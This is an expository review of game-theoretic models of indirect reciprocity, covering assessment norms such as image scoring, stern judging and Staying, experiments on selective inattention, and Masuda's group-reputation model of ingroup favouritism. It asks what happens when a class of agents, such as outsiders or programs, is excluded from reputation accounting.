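# Indirect reciprocity when one class of agents is left out of reputation accounting

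## How reputation sustains cooperation between strangers

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation based on reputation. One person helps another, and a third person who sees or hears of it later helps the helper. The first two need never meet again, whereas in direct reciprocity the same pair trade favours over time. The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term and considered moral systems to be systems of indirect reciprocity.

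Indirect reciprocity depends on a record of how people behave, and that record can have gaps. A community might keep track of how its members treat each other but not of how they treat some other class of agents, such as foreigners, members of a rival clan or computer programs. Members might then go on helping each other while outsiders get nothing. Or the gap might protect people who never help anyone, and their advantage could make this behavior spread until cooperation fails among members too. Working out which would happen requires a model that specifies exactly what the record omits.

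### The donation game

The standard model is the donation game. Two agents are paired at random, and one is randomly chosen as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor can cooperate by helping, which gives the recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to the donor, or defect by refusing, which changes nothing for either agent. The recipient makes no decision. In this and later examples, b is 3 and c is 1. Helping loses the donor 1, so in a single game the donor does better by refusing, whoever the recipient is. But if every agent plays each role once, each gains 2 when everyone helps (3 received minus 1 given up) and nothing when everyone refuses.

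Third-party observers see what the donor did and update the donor's reputation, which most models reduce to "good" or "bad". Observers use an assessment rule to turn an act into a reputation, and donors use an action rule to decide whether to help, given the recipient's reputation. (Modellers also call the assessment rule a "social norm", though some use that name for the two rules together.) The most important action rule is that of the discriminator, who helps recipients with a good reputation and refuses those with a bad one. An unconditional defector helps nobody, and an unconditional helper helps everybody.

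An agent chooses its own conduct, but where the whole community shares one opinion of each member, it cannot on its own change the rule by which others judge it. Modelers therefore hold this assessment rule fixed and look for the conduct that benefits an agent most under it.

### When a rare defector fails

In these models, strategies that earn more become more common, either because successful agents leave more offspring or because others copy them. A rare strategy invades if it earns more than the resident strategies. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can earn more.

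In a population of discriminators who all have good reputations, each agent gives up 10 and receives 30 over ten turns as donor and ten as recipient, for a net gain of 20. A single unconditional defector who also starts in good standing receives help until its first turn as donor, which on average brings it about one benefit of 3. It then refuses a good recipient, observers mark it bad, and nobody helps it again. It ends with about 3, compared with 20 for each resident, so it cannot invade.

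The same defector in a population of unconditional helpers would collect 30 while each helper earned 20, so defection would spread. In a population of defectors, everybody earns nothing, and a lone discriminator can only do worse, because it occasionally gives up some of its payoff to help a defector it has not yet identified. Universal defection is therefore also stable, and discriminators have to be numerous before they earn more than defectors.

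*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998), the study that set off most later modelling, uses an assessment rule called image scoring. The rule raises a donor's score by one for each act of help and lowers it by one for each refusal, whoever the recipient was. In one simulation, 100 agents started with random thresholds for the score a recipient must have to get help, and each played on average only 2.5 times per generation. By generation 166 they all had the same strategy: help anyone whose score is at least zero. Nowak and Sigmund also analysed a simplified version with two reputations and only two strategies, discriminators, who help recipients with a good reputation, and defectors, who never help. They derived the share of discriminators above which defectors lose ground. If the benefit to the recipient (b) is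 3, the cost to the donor (c) is 1, agents play an average of ten rounds per lifetime and everyone's last act is known, that share is about 41%. If donors know the reputations of only a fraction q of the population, discriminators can be stable only if q exceeds c/b, which is one third in this example.

Cooperation can also last when agents adjust their conduct by learning rather than through selection over generations. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that this can happen under suitable assessment rules if the agents weight future payoffs by more than c/b and nearly always know each other's reputations.

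People do act on such scores. The review *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment in which Wedekind and Milinski let Swiss students pay 2 francs to give another player 4 francs. The students used pseudonyms and had no chance of direct repayment. Before deciding, each donor saw how often the recipient had given to others. According to the review, the prediction "help and you shall receive" was borne out.

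### Why refusing the bad must be allowed

Nowak and Sigmund's longer simulations did not stabilize. Discriminators displaced defectors, unconditional helpers then drifted in among the discriminators, and their presence let defectors return. Image scoring is partly responsible, because a discriminator has to refuse to help recipients with bad reputations, and refusing lowers its own reputation.

Other assessment rules also consider the recipient's reputation. Theorists most often compare four of these rules, which assign the same reputations for acts toward good recipients and differ only for acts toward bad ones. The table shows the donor's reputation after each act under each rule, as defined in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023).

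| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

The last column shows whether each norm allows justified defection, in which a donor refuses to help a recipient with a bad reputation and keeps their own good reputation. Simple standing and stern judging allow it, but image scoring and shunning do not.

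What this is worth to a donor can be put in figures. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, calculate the long-run value of having a good reputation instead of a bad one. For all four rules in the table, in a population of discriminators, that value is exactly b. The reason is simple enough. An agent's next act as donor overwrites its reputation, and between two turns as donor it is a recipient once on average, so a good name buys one extra benefit. A donor should therefore help whenever

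(chance of a good name after helping − chance of a good name after refusing) × b > c.

When the recipient is good, the difference is 1 under every rule, so helping is in the donor's interest because it secures a good name worth 3 at a cost of 1. When the recipient is bad, a discriminator ought to refuse, but whether refusing is in its interest depends on the rule. Under simple standing the difference is 0, so refusing saves the cost and loses nothing. Under stern judging it is −1, so a donor who helped would bear the cost of 1 and also lose a good name worth 3. Under image scoring it is 1, so a discriminator that refuses saves 1 but forfeits 3, and an agent that helped everyone would do better.

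This weakness stays hidden while everyone is good, but mistakes expose it. A discriminator who refuses to help a wrongly blamed agent becomes bad, the next discriminator refuses to help that one, and bad reputations spread. Glynatsi and colleagues give an equation for the long-run share of good agents. In a population of discriminators under image scoring, that share is one half, however rare assessment errors are, provided some occur. Over one turn in each role, a discriminator then earns about 1, since it helps half the time and receives help half the time. An unconditional helper keeps its good reputation and earns about 2. Helpers therefore take over, and are then replaced by defectors, who would have earned nothing among discriminators. *A tale of two defectors*, an earlier analysis of the same problem, likewise concludes that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once errors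 occur, while a standing rule can.

Under shunning, as under image scoring, half of the agents in a population of discriminators have bad reputations. The two rules differ only in the reputation they assign for helping a bad recipient, which discriminators never do. Unlike under image scoring, an unconditional helper gains no advantage, because helping bad recipients gives it a bad reputation too. The population resists defectors but cooperates only half the time. Under simple standing or stern judging, 98% of agents are in good standing if 2% of assessments are wrong.

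Glynatsi and colleagues describe the evidence on whether people accept a refusal to help someone with a bad reputation as mixed. In one study, *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025) gave each participant one of 18 short scenarios in which an imaginary donor helped or refused an imaginary recipient, varying the reputations of both. Participants in effect placed the donor on a three-step scale of bad, neutral and good. Helping moved a donor up a step and refusing moved a donor down, but refusing a bad recipient left the donor's reputation unchanged. This rule is milder than stern judging, because a neutral donor earns no credit for refusing a bad recipient. In an evolutionary model with b at 3 and c at 1, cooperation under this rule rose to nearly 100%, though judgements of imaginary people may not show how participants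 would treat real ones.

### The leading eight

The table covers only rules that depend on the act and the recipient. A rule might also take into account the donor's previous reputation, and so treat a refusal by a good donor differently from the same refusal by a bad one. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched every rule of this wider kind and found eight that can maintain cooperation, which they named the "leading eight" (described in Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021, *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*). A population that uses one of these rules with its matching action rule cooperates almost fully when errors are rare, and no rare alternative can invade it as long as b is greater than c.

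Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, list what the eight share:

- Good donors help good recipients and keep their good reputation by doing so.
- A donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor refuses a bad recipient and stays good.
- A bad donor who helps a good recipient becomes good again.

Three verdicts remain open: those on a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses to help one. Each verdict can be good or bad, which gives eight possible norms. These include simple standing and stern judging but not image scoring or shunning, under which a good donor gets a bad reputation for refusing to help a bad recipient.

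### Errors and disagreement

Even a sound rule tolerates only so many mistakes. For simple standing and stern judging, Glynatsi and colleagues derive the condition

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)],

where μ is the chance that observers assign the wrong reputation, μₑ the chance that intended help fails to come off, and ε the chance that a refusal passes for help. If each of these is 10%, the benefit must be at least 1.54 times the cost, and a ratio of 3 clears that easily. If wrong assessments are the only errors, a ratio of 3 suffices until a third of them are wrong. Errors narrow the gap between what a helper and a refuser can expect, and that gap is the donor's whole reason to pay.

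All of this assumes that reputations are public, so everyone holds the same opinion of a given agent, even if that opinion is mistaken. When reputations are private, each observer keeps its own record, and two observers may disagree about the same agent. A record may also be shared within each group but not between groups. Errors do more damage when reputations are private, because one disagreement leads to others. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki illustrate this with three agents who begin by thinking well of each other. The second helps the first, but the third misjudges the act and marks the second as bad. The third then refuses to help the second and considers the refusal justified. The first and second agents still think the second is good, so they see the refusal as unprovoked and mark the third as bad.

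In simulations by Schmid and colleagues, observers misread 5% of the acts they saw. Agents who followed one of the leading eight rules regarded each other as bad 11.6% of the time, more than twice the error rate. The exact figure is specific to that population, which also contained unconditional helpers and defectors in equal numbers, but disagreement exceeded the error rate under the other leading rules as well.

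Private opinions damage stern judging most, though it works very well when reputations are public. Under this rule, the observer's verdict on the donor is reversed whenever the two disagree about the recipient. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki find that in the long run only half the population thinks well of any given agent, defectors included. Discriminators then help and refuse as if at random, and cooperation collapses. Under simple standing, an observer who thinks badly of the recipient approves of the donor whether or not the donor helps, so many disagreements do no further harm. Of the 16 possible rules based only on the donor's act and the recipient's reputation, simple standing is the one that can keep cooperation stable over a wide range of conditions when opinions are private. If b/c is too high, agents who think well of everyone invade, and if it is too low, image scorers do. When one assessment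 in ten is wrong, cooperation can be stable at a b/c of 3.

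## What it means to leave a class out of the accounts

A community can exclude a class of agents from any of the three roles in the donation game. If it excludes the class as recipients, observers do not assess how others treat its members, or they assess it by a different rule. If it excludes the class as donors, observers do not assess what its members do. If it excludes the class as observers, nobody acts on its members' opinions. A class can be excluded from some roles and not others. For example, people think badly of an adult who mistreats an infant, but they do not hold the infant's own conduct against it or act on its opinions of other people.

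### Exclusion as donors and as observers

If nobody assesses an agent's acts, helping cannot improve its reputation, so it has no reputational reason to help. Discriminators still have to decide how to treat such an agent. They help it if they presume it is good and refuse if they presume it is bad, regardless of how often it helps others.

Excluding a class of agents as observers changes the incentives of other agents. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) analyses a case in which Alice decides whether to help Bob, only Charlie is watching, and Alice cannot infer Charlie's opinion of Bob from her own. Her opinion of Bob then does not affect what she will earn later, because only Charlie's opinion of her matters. If a good reputation with Charlie is worth more than what she gives up by helping, she should help Bob whatever she thinks of him. Otherwise, she should refuse.

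Now suppose that nobody listens to Charlie. Alice then loses nothing by refusing, even if the community's assessment rule protects Bob. If members of an excluded class are usually the only witnesses to what people do to them, discounting their word has the same effect as not assessing acts toward them.

Whether people give weight to artificial agents' judgments seems to depend on the setting. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* cites an experiment in which 958 Dutch participants rated automated decision-making more useful than human experts in important judicial decisions. It cites another in which participants considered a human judge's decisions procedurally fairer than a robot judge's in consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing.

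### Ignored, excused and blamed conduct

Excluding outsiders as recipients bears most directly on whether defectors can spread, because a person can then refuse to help them and keep a good reputation. Conduct toward outsiders is *ignored* if it leaves the donor's reputation unchanged. It is *excused* if observers mark the donor good afterwards, even for refusing to help. Observers may also *blame* members for helping outsiders, so that a helper becomes bad and a refuser good. If conduct toward outsiders is *counted*, observers judge it like any other act, and there is no exclusion.

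The table shows one donor's reputation after each of five encounters. The donor and every insider it meets start with a good reputation. The donor's reputation is always good after it helps an insider and bad after it refuses one.

| Encounter | Counted | Ignored | Excused | Helping blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Helps an insider | good | good | good | good |
| 2. Refuses an outsider | bad | good | good | good |
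| 3. Refuses an insider | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| 4. Refuses an outsider | bad | bad | good | good |
| 5. Helps an outsider | good | bad | good | bad |

Ignoring and excusing give the same result until the fourth encounter. If observers ignore conduct toward outsiders, the donor remains bad because it refused an insider, and it can regain its good name only by helping an insider. If they excuse it, the donor regains its good name by turning an outsider away, although it has helped nobody since the refusal. Unlike ignoring, excusing therefore corrupts the record of how insiders treat each other. Suppose that after each encounter the donor meets an insider who is a discriminator and can help it. The donor then receives help four times if conduct toward outsiders is excused, three times if helping them is blamed, and twice if their treatment is counted or ignored. Whether defectors can survive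 by exploiting such differences depends on the payoffs and on how often insiders meet outsiders.

The standard assessment rules already treat recipients with bad reputations in most of these ways. Under image scoring, acts toward them count as usual. Under simple standing, donors can refuse to help them without losing their good reputation, and under stern judging, helping them earns the donor a bad one. A community has the kind of double standard that Naoki Masuda modelled if it treats a whole class in one of these ways but judges acts among insiders by the ordinary rule.

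### What does not count as exclusion by label

The outsiders in the table are excluded because of a label, such as "foreigner" or "computer program", and nothing they do changes that. Anyone can also be excluded for having a bad reputation, but this kind of exclusion usually ends when the person's conduct improves. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) similarly distinguishes group reputations based on externally assigned labels from those that arise from how agents behave.

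A community can dislike a class, or treat it badly, without excluding it from reputation accounting. If a shopkeeper overcharges tourists and his neighbours think less of him for it, conduct toward tourists counts. Experiments on how people treat a class therefore do not settle whether the class is excluded. For instance, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that in all five of its games, people's choices toward AI partners led to lower payoffs than their choices toward humans. A third party might still have thought worse of them for those choices.

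Exclusion also differs from missing information, because it persists even when everyone knows who did what to whom. In the model of *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, the donor and the observer each know the recipient's reputation only with some probability. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* makes a similar assumption, and its agents treat a partner as good if they cannot see its reputation. These gaps affect all agents alike, and better records would close them.

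### The Staying norm

None of the four standard rules ignores acts toward bad recipients. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, propose a rule that does, called Staying. They reason that an observer may regret either verdict on a donor who meets a bad recipient, and may prefer not to look. They therefore let observers first choose whether to assess the donor or preserve the donor's existing reputation. Under Staying, observers assess the donor by image scoring if the recipient is good, and preserve the donor's reputation if the recipient is bad.

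The model has a very large population of unconditional helpers, unconditional defectors and discriminators. They play indefinitely many games and share one public record. Intended help fails with probability e₁, and observers assign the wrong reputation with probability e₂. Since only acts toward good recipients enter the record, a defector is in good standing only by mistake, with probability e₂. A helper or a discriminator is in good standing with probability (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂. If both error rates are 1%, defectors are in good standing 1% of the time and the other two types 98% of the time.

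In a population of defectors and discriminators, Sasaki and colleagues find that discriminators spread under Staying once their share exceeds

e₂c / [λ(b − c)], where λ = (1 − e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Under image scoring, simple standing, stern judging and shunning, the threshold is

c / (λb).

With b at 3, c at 1 and both error rates at 1%, discriminators need to make up about 34% of the population under the four standard rules but only about 0.5% under Staying.

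The gap arises when nearly everyone is a defector and nearly every recipient therefore has a bad reputation. Under simple standing and stern judging, a defector gains a good reputation by refusing to help another defector, and discriminators then waste help on it. Under image scoring and shunning, a discriminator gets a bad reputation by refusing to help a defector, and other discriminators then refuse to help it. Under Staying, neither encounter changes anyone's reputation, so a few discriminators can still recognize and help each other.

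Staying also keeps out unconditional helpers, who undermine image scoring. They have good reputations exactly as often as discriminators do, but they also help the bad, which lowers their payoff and brings them nothing in return. A population of discriminators is evolutionarily stable as long as errors are small. If observers never err, discriminators take over from any starting mixture that contains them.

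Strict standing, one of the leading eight, produces the same reputations as Staying. Its observers watch what a donor does to a bad recipient and then leave the donor's reputation unchanged. Staying requires less effort because its observers don't need to watch these interactions. Sasaki and colleagues argue that this difference matters because assessment takes effort and some agents will rely on reputations that others have worked out.

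The equivalence helps show where Staying fails. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, tested 1,048,576 combinations of action rule and assessment rule in games where two players act at the same time. Discriminators using strict standing are stable in every prisoner's dilemma they consider, including the donation game. They are not stable in stag hunts, where each player does best by matching the other's choice. A discriminator in bad standing still cooperates with a good partner, so a good partner who punishes it by defecting gives up the higher payoff from mutual cooperation. An unconditional cooperator gets that payoff, stays in good standing and spreads. Ignoring how players treat those in bad standing therefore supports discriminators only in games where defecting against bad players also gives the higher payoff.

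The stability result also depends on a shared record. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) proves that reputations under Staying settle at a unique long-run level whether opinions are public or private, but this convergence does not establish that cooperation survives invasion when opinions are private.

### Selective inattention in experiments

Staying assumes that people disregard how others treat those with bad reputations. This behaviour is called selective inattention, a term from psychology for not noticing or acknowledging details that one would rather not know. Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation*, looked for it among 152 students at two Japanese universities. In each of more than 50 rounds, a student could pay 100 points to give a recipient 300. A computer controlled the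 recipients, and the students never interacted with each other.

Before deciding whether to help, a student could uncover up to four of ten items about the recipient. Five items showed whether the recipient had helped or refused in each of their last five rounds. The other five showed how often the recipient's partner in each of those rounds had helped others, on a scale from 0 to 5. Okada and colleagues classed people who scored 3 or more as good and those who scored lower as bad.

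Some students looked first at whom the recipient had faced. If those people were good, the recipient's own behaviour strongly affected whether the student helped (logistic regression coefficient 1.40). If they were bad, the coefficient fell to 0.27 and was not statistically significant. Students uncovered the recipient's behaviour more than 60% of the time after seeing whom the recipient had faced, so when those people were bad, students often had the information but did not use it.

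Okada and colleagues consider this fully consistent with Staying, but the evidence is limited. The result for bad people rests on 254 decisions, too few to rule out a modest effect. The experiment recorded whether students helped the recipient but did not ask them to judge the recipient. Students who first saw that a recipient had refused someone did consider the refused person's record, and were less willing to help if that person had been generous.

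In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) asked people directly for their judgments in three experiments, each with 200 participants recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing service. Participants read about a restaurant worker asked to take over a colleague's night shift, a neighbour asked for personal advice, or a player in a giving game. They rated this person, the donor, on three statements, for a total score between 3 and 15.

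Donors who refused a bad recipient got a median rating of 9, the exact midpoint, in all three experiments. Ratings clustered there, so the median does not reflect a split between approving and disapproving participants. But donors who helped a bad recipient got a median of 11 or 12, about as high as those who helped a good one, whereas under Staying that help would not improve the donor's reputation. Participants seem to have withheld judgment only when the donor refused.

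A midpoint rating could mean that participants had no opinion, or that they would leave the donor's earlier reputation unchanged. Results from the 2025 scenarios of Yamamoto and colleagues, which specified the earlier reputation, favour the second reading. Real observers may therefore follow a one-sided version of Staying, in which helping someone with a bad reputation affects the donor's reputation but refusing to help them does not.

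### Negative indirect reciprocity

Refusing help is a fairly mild penalty. In *How Exploitation Launched Human Cooperation*, Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019) study a harsher one, which they call negative indirect reciprocity, where the community tolerates exploitation of people with bad reputations. Their example is Yasawa Island in Fiji, where villagers do communal work at least weekly. Interviews and vignette studies there indicate that people gossip about a villager who persistently fails to contribute, and that others then steal his crops anonymously, often because of an old grudge. The village would normally investigate a theft, but it ignores one when the victim has a bad reputation.

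In the model, agents repeatedly face one of two situations. With probability 1 − ρ they play a theft game, in which an agent can take t from a random peer, who loses d. A thief gets a bad reputation if the victim's reputation was good. If the victim's reputation was bad, the theft is ignored and the thief's reputation doesn't change. Passing up a chance to steal doesn't improve an agent's reputation, because nobody notices it.

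With probability ρ, agents play a contribution game, in which an agent can provide a public benefit at a cost c and gain a good reputation. Here c is the cost of contributing, not of helping one recipient. Observers may or may not hold a failure to contribute against an agent.

Bhui and colleagues compare four strategies:

- Reputational cooperators contribute and steal only from people with bad reputations.
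- Obligate defectors steal from everyone and never contribute.
- Stingy types steal only from people with bad reputations and never contribute.
- Mafiosos steal from everyone but contribute.

Suppose that groups form at random and observers make no mistakes. In a population of reputational cooperators, each cooperator stays in good standing, so nobody steals from it. A rare defector is always in bad standing. It gains t from each theft and loses d to others, and it saves the cost of contributing. Cooperators resist defectors if

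(1 − ρ)(d − t) > ρc.

The left side is the loss that a good name prevents, and the right side is what a player gives up to keep it. Stingy types are easier to resist, since they lose d without gaining t from the well-regarded. Mafiosos are also a threat because they regain their good name with each contribution and lose it with each theft, so they are in good standing a share ρ of the time. Cooperators resist them if (1 − ρ)d > t. If a thief gains 1 from a theft, the victim loses 3, and a contributor gives up 1, both conditions hold as long as contribution games make up less than two thirds of all situations.

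Theft must therefore harm the victim more than it benefits the thief. Bhui and colleagues consider this plausible for early human groups, in which the strong and healthy could rob the sick, the injured and the old. They envisage three stages:

1. Agents do not yet try to improve their reputations, which recover only through good fortune. Restraint from theft is stable if d is greater than t.
2. Agents notice opportunities to earn a good name by contributing, but nobody holds it against them if they do not.
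3. Observers also mark down those who fail to contribute.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in the third stage than in the second. Defectors already have bad reputations, so the additional blame falls mainly on cooperators whose contributions went unrecognized. Suppose that half of all situations are contribution games, and that observers miss a tenth of contributions and mistake restraint for theft a tenth of the time. In the model, if observers overlook failures to contribute, cooperators are in good standing 91% of the time, and the net harm of a theft, d − t, must be at least 1.10 times the cost of contributing to keep defectors out. If observers always penalize failures to contribute, cooperators are in good standing 83% of the time, and the net harm must be at least 1.20 times the cost.

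The threat of theft can sustain contributions to communal defence or a public feast as well as restraint, because a good reputation protects people's property. But when groups form at random, neither condition depends on the value of the public benefit, so the same threat can uphold useless or harmful customs. Bhui and colleagues regard this as a strength of the model, since such customs exist. They mention female infibulation and the eating of dead relatives, which spread the brain disease kuru. Beneficial contributions have an advantage if contributors tend to be grouped together, because they then share in the benefits they provide.

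### A class that cannot earn its way back

In both models, exclusion encourages good behaviour because standing depends on conduct. A bad agent recovers under Staying by helping a good recipient, and under negative indirect reciprocity by contributing. Murase and Hilbe examine sixteen other norms under which bad donors defect and the community forgives them anyway. The most robust strategy that Peña and colleagues found is the "contrite discriminator", which cooperates with everyone while its own standing is bad. Combined with an assessment rule that restores its good standing when it does so, the strategy is stable in every class of two-player dilemma they consider, as long as errors are very rare.

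If birth or manufacture fixes who belongs to the excluded class, none of these routes is open, because helping cannot turn a foreigner into a native or a program into a person. Members of such a class are like someone with a permanently bad reputation, and the models imply that they have no reputational reason to cooperate. In the theft game, others will rob them whether or not they contribute, so contributing costs c and prevents no theft. Their best strategy is to steal whenever they can. Observers who saw this might conclude that the class deserved to be excluded, although the exclusion caused the stealing.

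In the first stage of the theft model, agents cannot deliberately repair a bad reputation, but the threat of exploitation still restrains them because they have a good reputation to lose. An agent excluded from the start has no such reputation.

A fixed label is also less informative about conduct than a reputation. With error rates of 1%, 99% of defectors but only 2% of discriminators have a bad reputation under Staying, so agents who refuse to help those with bad reputations seldom refuse a cooperator. A label assigned at birth applies equally to the helpful and unhelpful members of a class, so refusing them all does not direct help toward those who give it.

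Earned exclusion also affects few acts where cooperation is working. In a population of discriminators with the same error rates, about 2% of recipients are in bad standing at any time, so about 2% of acts go unassessed. If a fixed class that makes up a third of recipients is excluded, a third of acts go unassessed, however well its members behave.

Bhui and colleagues define reputation in a way that allows for this exclusion. A person in good standing has enough friends, allies or social connections that harming them has consequences for the perpetrator. People can lack friends because they behaved badly, but also because they are new, poor or foreign. Bhui and colleagues write that exploiters need no intention to enforce anything and "merely selfishly exploit friendless, low-status victims", and they see a possible modern parallel in schoolyard bullying. A thief gains by robbing such victims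 whether or not they have done anything wrong. A thief who robs a well-connected insider still loses good standing, so insiders can remain protected from each other even though the fixed class is unprotected.

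## Double standards that keep cooperation inside the group

Insiders may keep cooperating with each other even if they never help a class that cannot earn a good reputation. In *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, Masuda (2012) worked out which assessment rules allow this. Experiments by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues had suggested that people favour their own group because they expect its members to repay them, but no model of indirect reciprocity had yet accounted for this favouritism.

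### Three rules for two kinds of encounter

Masuda's model divides the population into infinitely many groups, each infinitely large. Agents play the donation game repeatedly, and a share r of their encounters are with members of their own group. No two agents meet twice, so direct reciprocity cannot occur.

Members know each other's individual reputations. They know outsiders only by the reputation of their group, which they apply to everyone in it. The assumption comes from social psychology, where "outgroup homogeneity" means the tendency to see outsiders as more alike than they are. Judging outsiders by their group also spares people the effort of remembering each one.

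A donor's conduct can therefore affect two reputations, its own and its group's.

| Recipient | What the donor looks at | What the donor's own group updates | What other groups update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | the recipient's own reputation | the donor's own reputation | nothing |
| Outsider | the reputation of the recipient's group | the donor's own reputation | the reputation of the donor's group |

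Each of the three updates has its own assessment rule. A group uses its internal rule to judge what its members do to each other and its border rule to judge what they do to outsiders. Other groups use the external rule to judge those acts toward outsiders. A group has a double standard if its internal and border rules differ.

Suppose a baker refuses to help a traveller from another village that has a good reputation. If the baker's neighbours use stern judging as their border rule, they think worse of him and will refuse to help him when he needs it. If their border rule excuses such refusals, he stays in good standing. People in other villages apply the external rule and, because they cannot tell the baker from his neighbours, may think worse of his whole village.

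Each of the three can be any of the 16 possible rules based on the donor's act and the recipient's reputation. That makes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations, which Masuda calls social norms. Donors can help everyone, nobody, only those in good standing or only those in bad standing, and they can choose separately for insiders and outsiders. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 action rules, and 65,536 pairs of action rule and norm.

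Under each of these rules, the judgment of a donor's latest act replaces the donor's old reputation. The model therefore covers groups that count, excuse or blame what their members do to outsiders, but not groups that ignore it.

### Searching for stable combinations

Masuda checked all 65,536 pairs by computer. Observers occasionally assign the wrong reputation, so a few agents are always in bad standing even where everyone behaves well. The payoffs below apply when such errors are very rare.

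The first test is against a single mutant, an agent who follows a different action rule from everyone else in its group. Because the group is infinite, the mutant can change its own reputation but not the group's. Many pairs of norm and action rule are duplicates that differ only in which reputation is called "good", and removing them leaves 16,384. Of these, 588 resist any lone mutant and give the residents a positive payoff. No norm supports more than one such action rule. Universal defection remains stable under every norm.

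The second test is against a whole group of mutants, who together can change their group's reputation. Suppose the external rule approves of anything a donor does to an outsider. In a population where everyone helps everyone, a group whose members help only each other would then keep its good reputation. It would still receive help from outsiders without giving them any, and would earn more than the other groups.

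Masuda considered two ways a mutant group might arise. In the first, a new action rule has spread through one group, which still uses the same norm as everyone else. Of the 588 pairs, 440 resist such groups, and in 270 of them members always help each other. In the second, the mutant group comes from another population and brings its own norm. No pair does strictly better than every such newcomer, because some earn exactly as much as the residents. But 140 of the 270 pairs resist all newcomers except close variants of themselves, which differ only in how a group judges its own members.

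In all 270 pairs, members are discriminators toward each other, and the internal rule is simple standing, stern judging or shunning. Image scoring is absent because unconditional helpers still do better than discriminators under it. Shunning is less expected, since it leaves half of all discriminators in bad standing when there are no groups. With groups, a member who falls into bad standing by refusing to help a bad insider can recover in its next encounter with an outsider. According to Masuda's equations, 98% of members are in good standing if the border rule approves of every refusal to help an outsider, half of all encounters are with insiders, and 1% of assessments are wrong.

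### Full cooperation, partial favouritism and perfect favouritism

The 270 pairs produce three outcomes, which differ in how members treat outsiders. The payoffs in the table are for one turn in each role. The example assumes that b = 3, c = 1 and half of all encounters are with insiders. Since no norm appears in more than one pair, the numbers in the last two columns are also counts of norms.

| Outcome | Members help outsiders | Payoff | Example | Pairs, first scenario | Pairs, second scenario |
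|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | always | b − c | 2 | 18 | 8 |
| Partial favouritism | half the time | (b − c)(1 + r)/2 | 1.5 | 12 | 4 |
| Perfect favouritism | never | (b − c)r | 1 | 240 | 128 |

Under full cooperation, every group is in good standing, and donors help anyone whose group is in good standing. The external rule has to be simple standing or stern judging, so that a group stays in good standing when its members refuse to help a group in bad standing.

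Partial favouritism arises when the external rule is image scoring or shunning. Members are just as willing to help outsiders from good groups, but under these rules bad reputations spread from group to group, as they otherwise do between individuals, until half of all groups have a bad reputation. Three of the 12 norms also require r to exceed a minimum, which is about 0.41 for one norm and 0.5 for the other two. Below that minimum, a mutant group that refuses insiders and helps outsiders can invade.

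Under perfect favouritism, nobody helps an outsider, whatever the reputation of the outsider's group. Members always help each other, so a population can exclude all outsiders without defection spreading among insiders. But every agent is an outsider to every other group, so everyone loses the help those groups would have given, which halves the payoff in the example.

Of the 270 norms, 240 produce perfect favouritism. Donors who never help outsiders have no use for group reputations, so any of the 16 external rules is compatible with favouritism. Many of the 240 norms also differ only in how observers would judge a donor for helping an outsider, which no donor does. Masuda's analysis does not show how often populations would arrive at any of these norms, so the count does not establish that favouritism is the most likely outcome.

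### Why members must meet often enough

All 588 pairs resist single mutants on the same condition:

br > c.

With b at 3 and c at 1, more than a third of an agent's encounters must be with insiders.

The condition depends on the value of a good personal reputation. Without groups, that value is b. Here it is br, because only insiders take personal reputation into account, while outsiders can use only the reputation of the agent's group. An agent will therefore give up c to keep a good personal reputation only if br > c. The condition is the same for full cooperation and perfect favouritism, because a lone defector can still receive some help under either. Masuda points out that r plays the same role here as q, the share of reputations that donors know, in earlier models, where the condition was bq > c. Group reputations therefore don't allow indirect reciprocity to work in larger populations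 than before.

Under full cooperation, the condition also applies to helping outsiders. A member helps an outsider because other members would otherwise think badly of it, and their opinion affects it only when it needs their help. If b is 3, c is 1 and four fifths of a member's encounters are with outsiders, a good reputation in its own group is worth 0.6, which is less than c, so the member does better by refusing everyone. In this model, more contact with outsiders can therefore end cooperation with them.

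Competition between groups might sustain cooperation even when br is less than c. Masuda argues that defectors who spread through one group lower its average payoff, so rival groups might replace it. The replacement would have to happen faster than new mutants appear.

### Why a uniform standard removes favouritism

Perfect favouritism depends on the border rule, because members must be able to refuse outsiders and keep a good reputation in their own group. Otherwise they would stop receiving help from each other. In all 128 norms that survive the second scenario, a group rates its members as good when they refuse to help an outsider, whatever the reputation of the outsider's group. Some of these norms also rate members as good when they help outsiders, while others rate them as bad.

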